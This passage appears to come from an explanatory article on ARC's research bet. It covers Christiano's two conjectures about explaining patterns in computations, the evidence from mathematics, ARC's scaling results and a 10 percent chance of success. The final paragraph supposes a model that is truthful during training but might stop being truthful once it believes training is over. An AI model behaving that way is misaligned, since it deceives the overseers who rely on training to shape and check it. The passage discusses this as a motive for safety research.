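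This view combines two conjectures. The first is that every pattern in a computation has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the pattern. Mathematicians found and explained their patterns by hand. Gradient descent finds much more complicated patterns, so perhaps a similar automatic search could find the explanations. Christiano thinks this is less likely than not.

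The history of mathematics supports the second bet less strongly than the first. Some patterns in the prime numbers were easy to notice but took more than a century to prove. Mathematicians also tend to choose problems they have some hope of solving, whereas nobody chose the patterns in a language model for being easy to explain. ARC's own results are not very encouraging either, since its methods failed when the number of parameters rose from 32 to 432.

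Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes human researchers. The potential reward is large enough to justify the attempt, because someone who knew why a model tells the truth during training could predict whether it would stop once it believed that training was over. Christiano also says that ARC's approach is now specific enough that, if it fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
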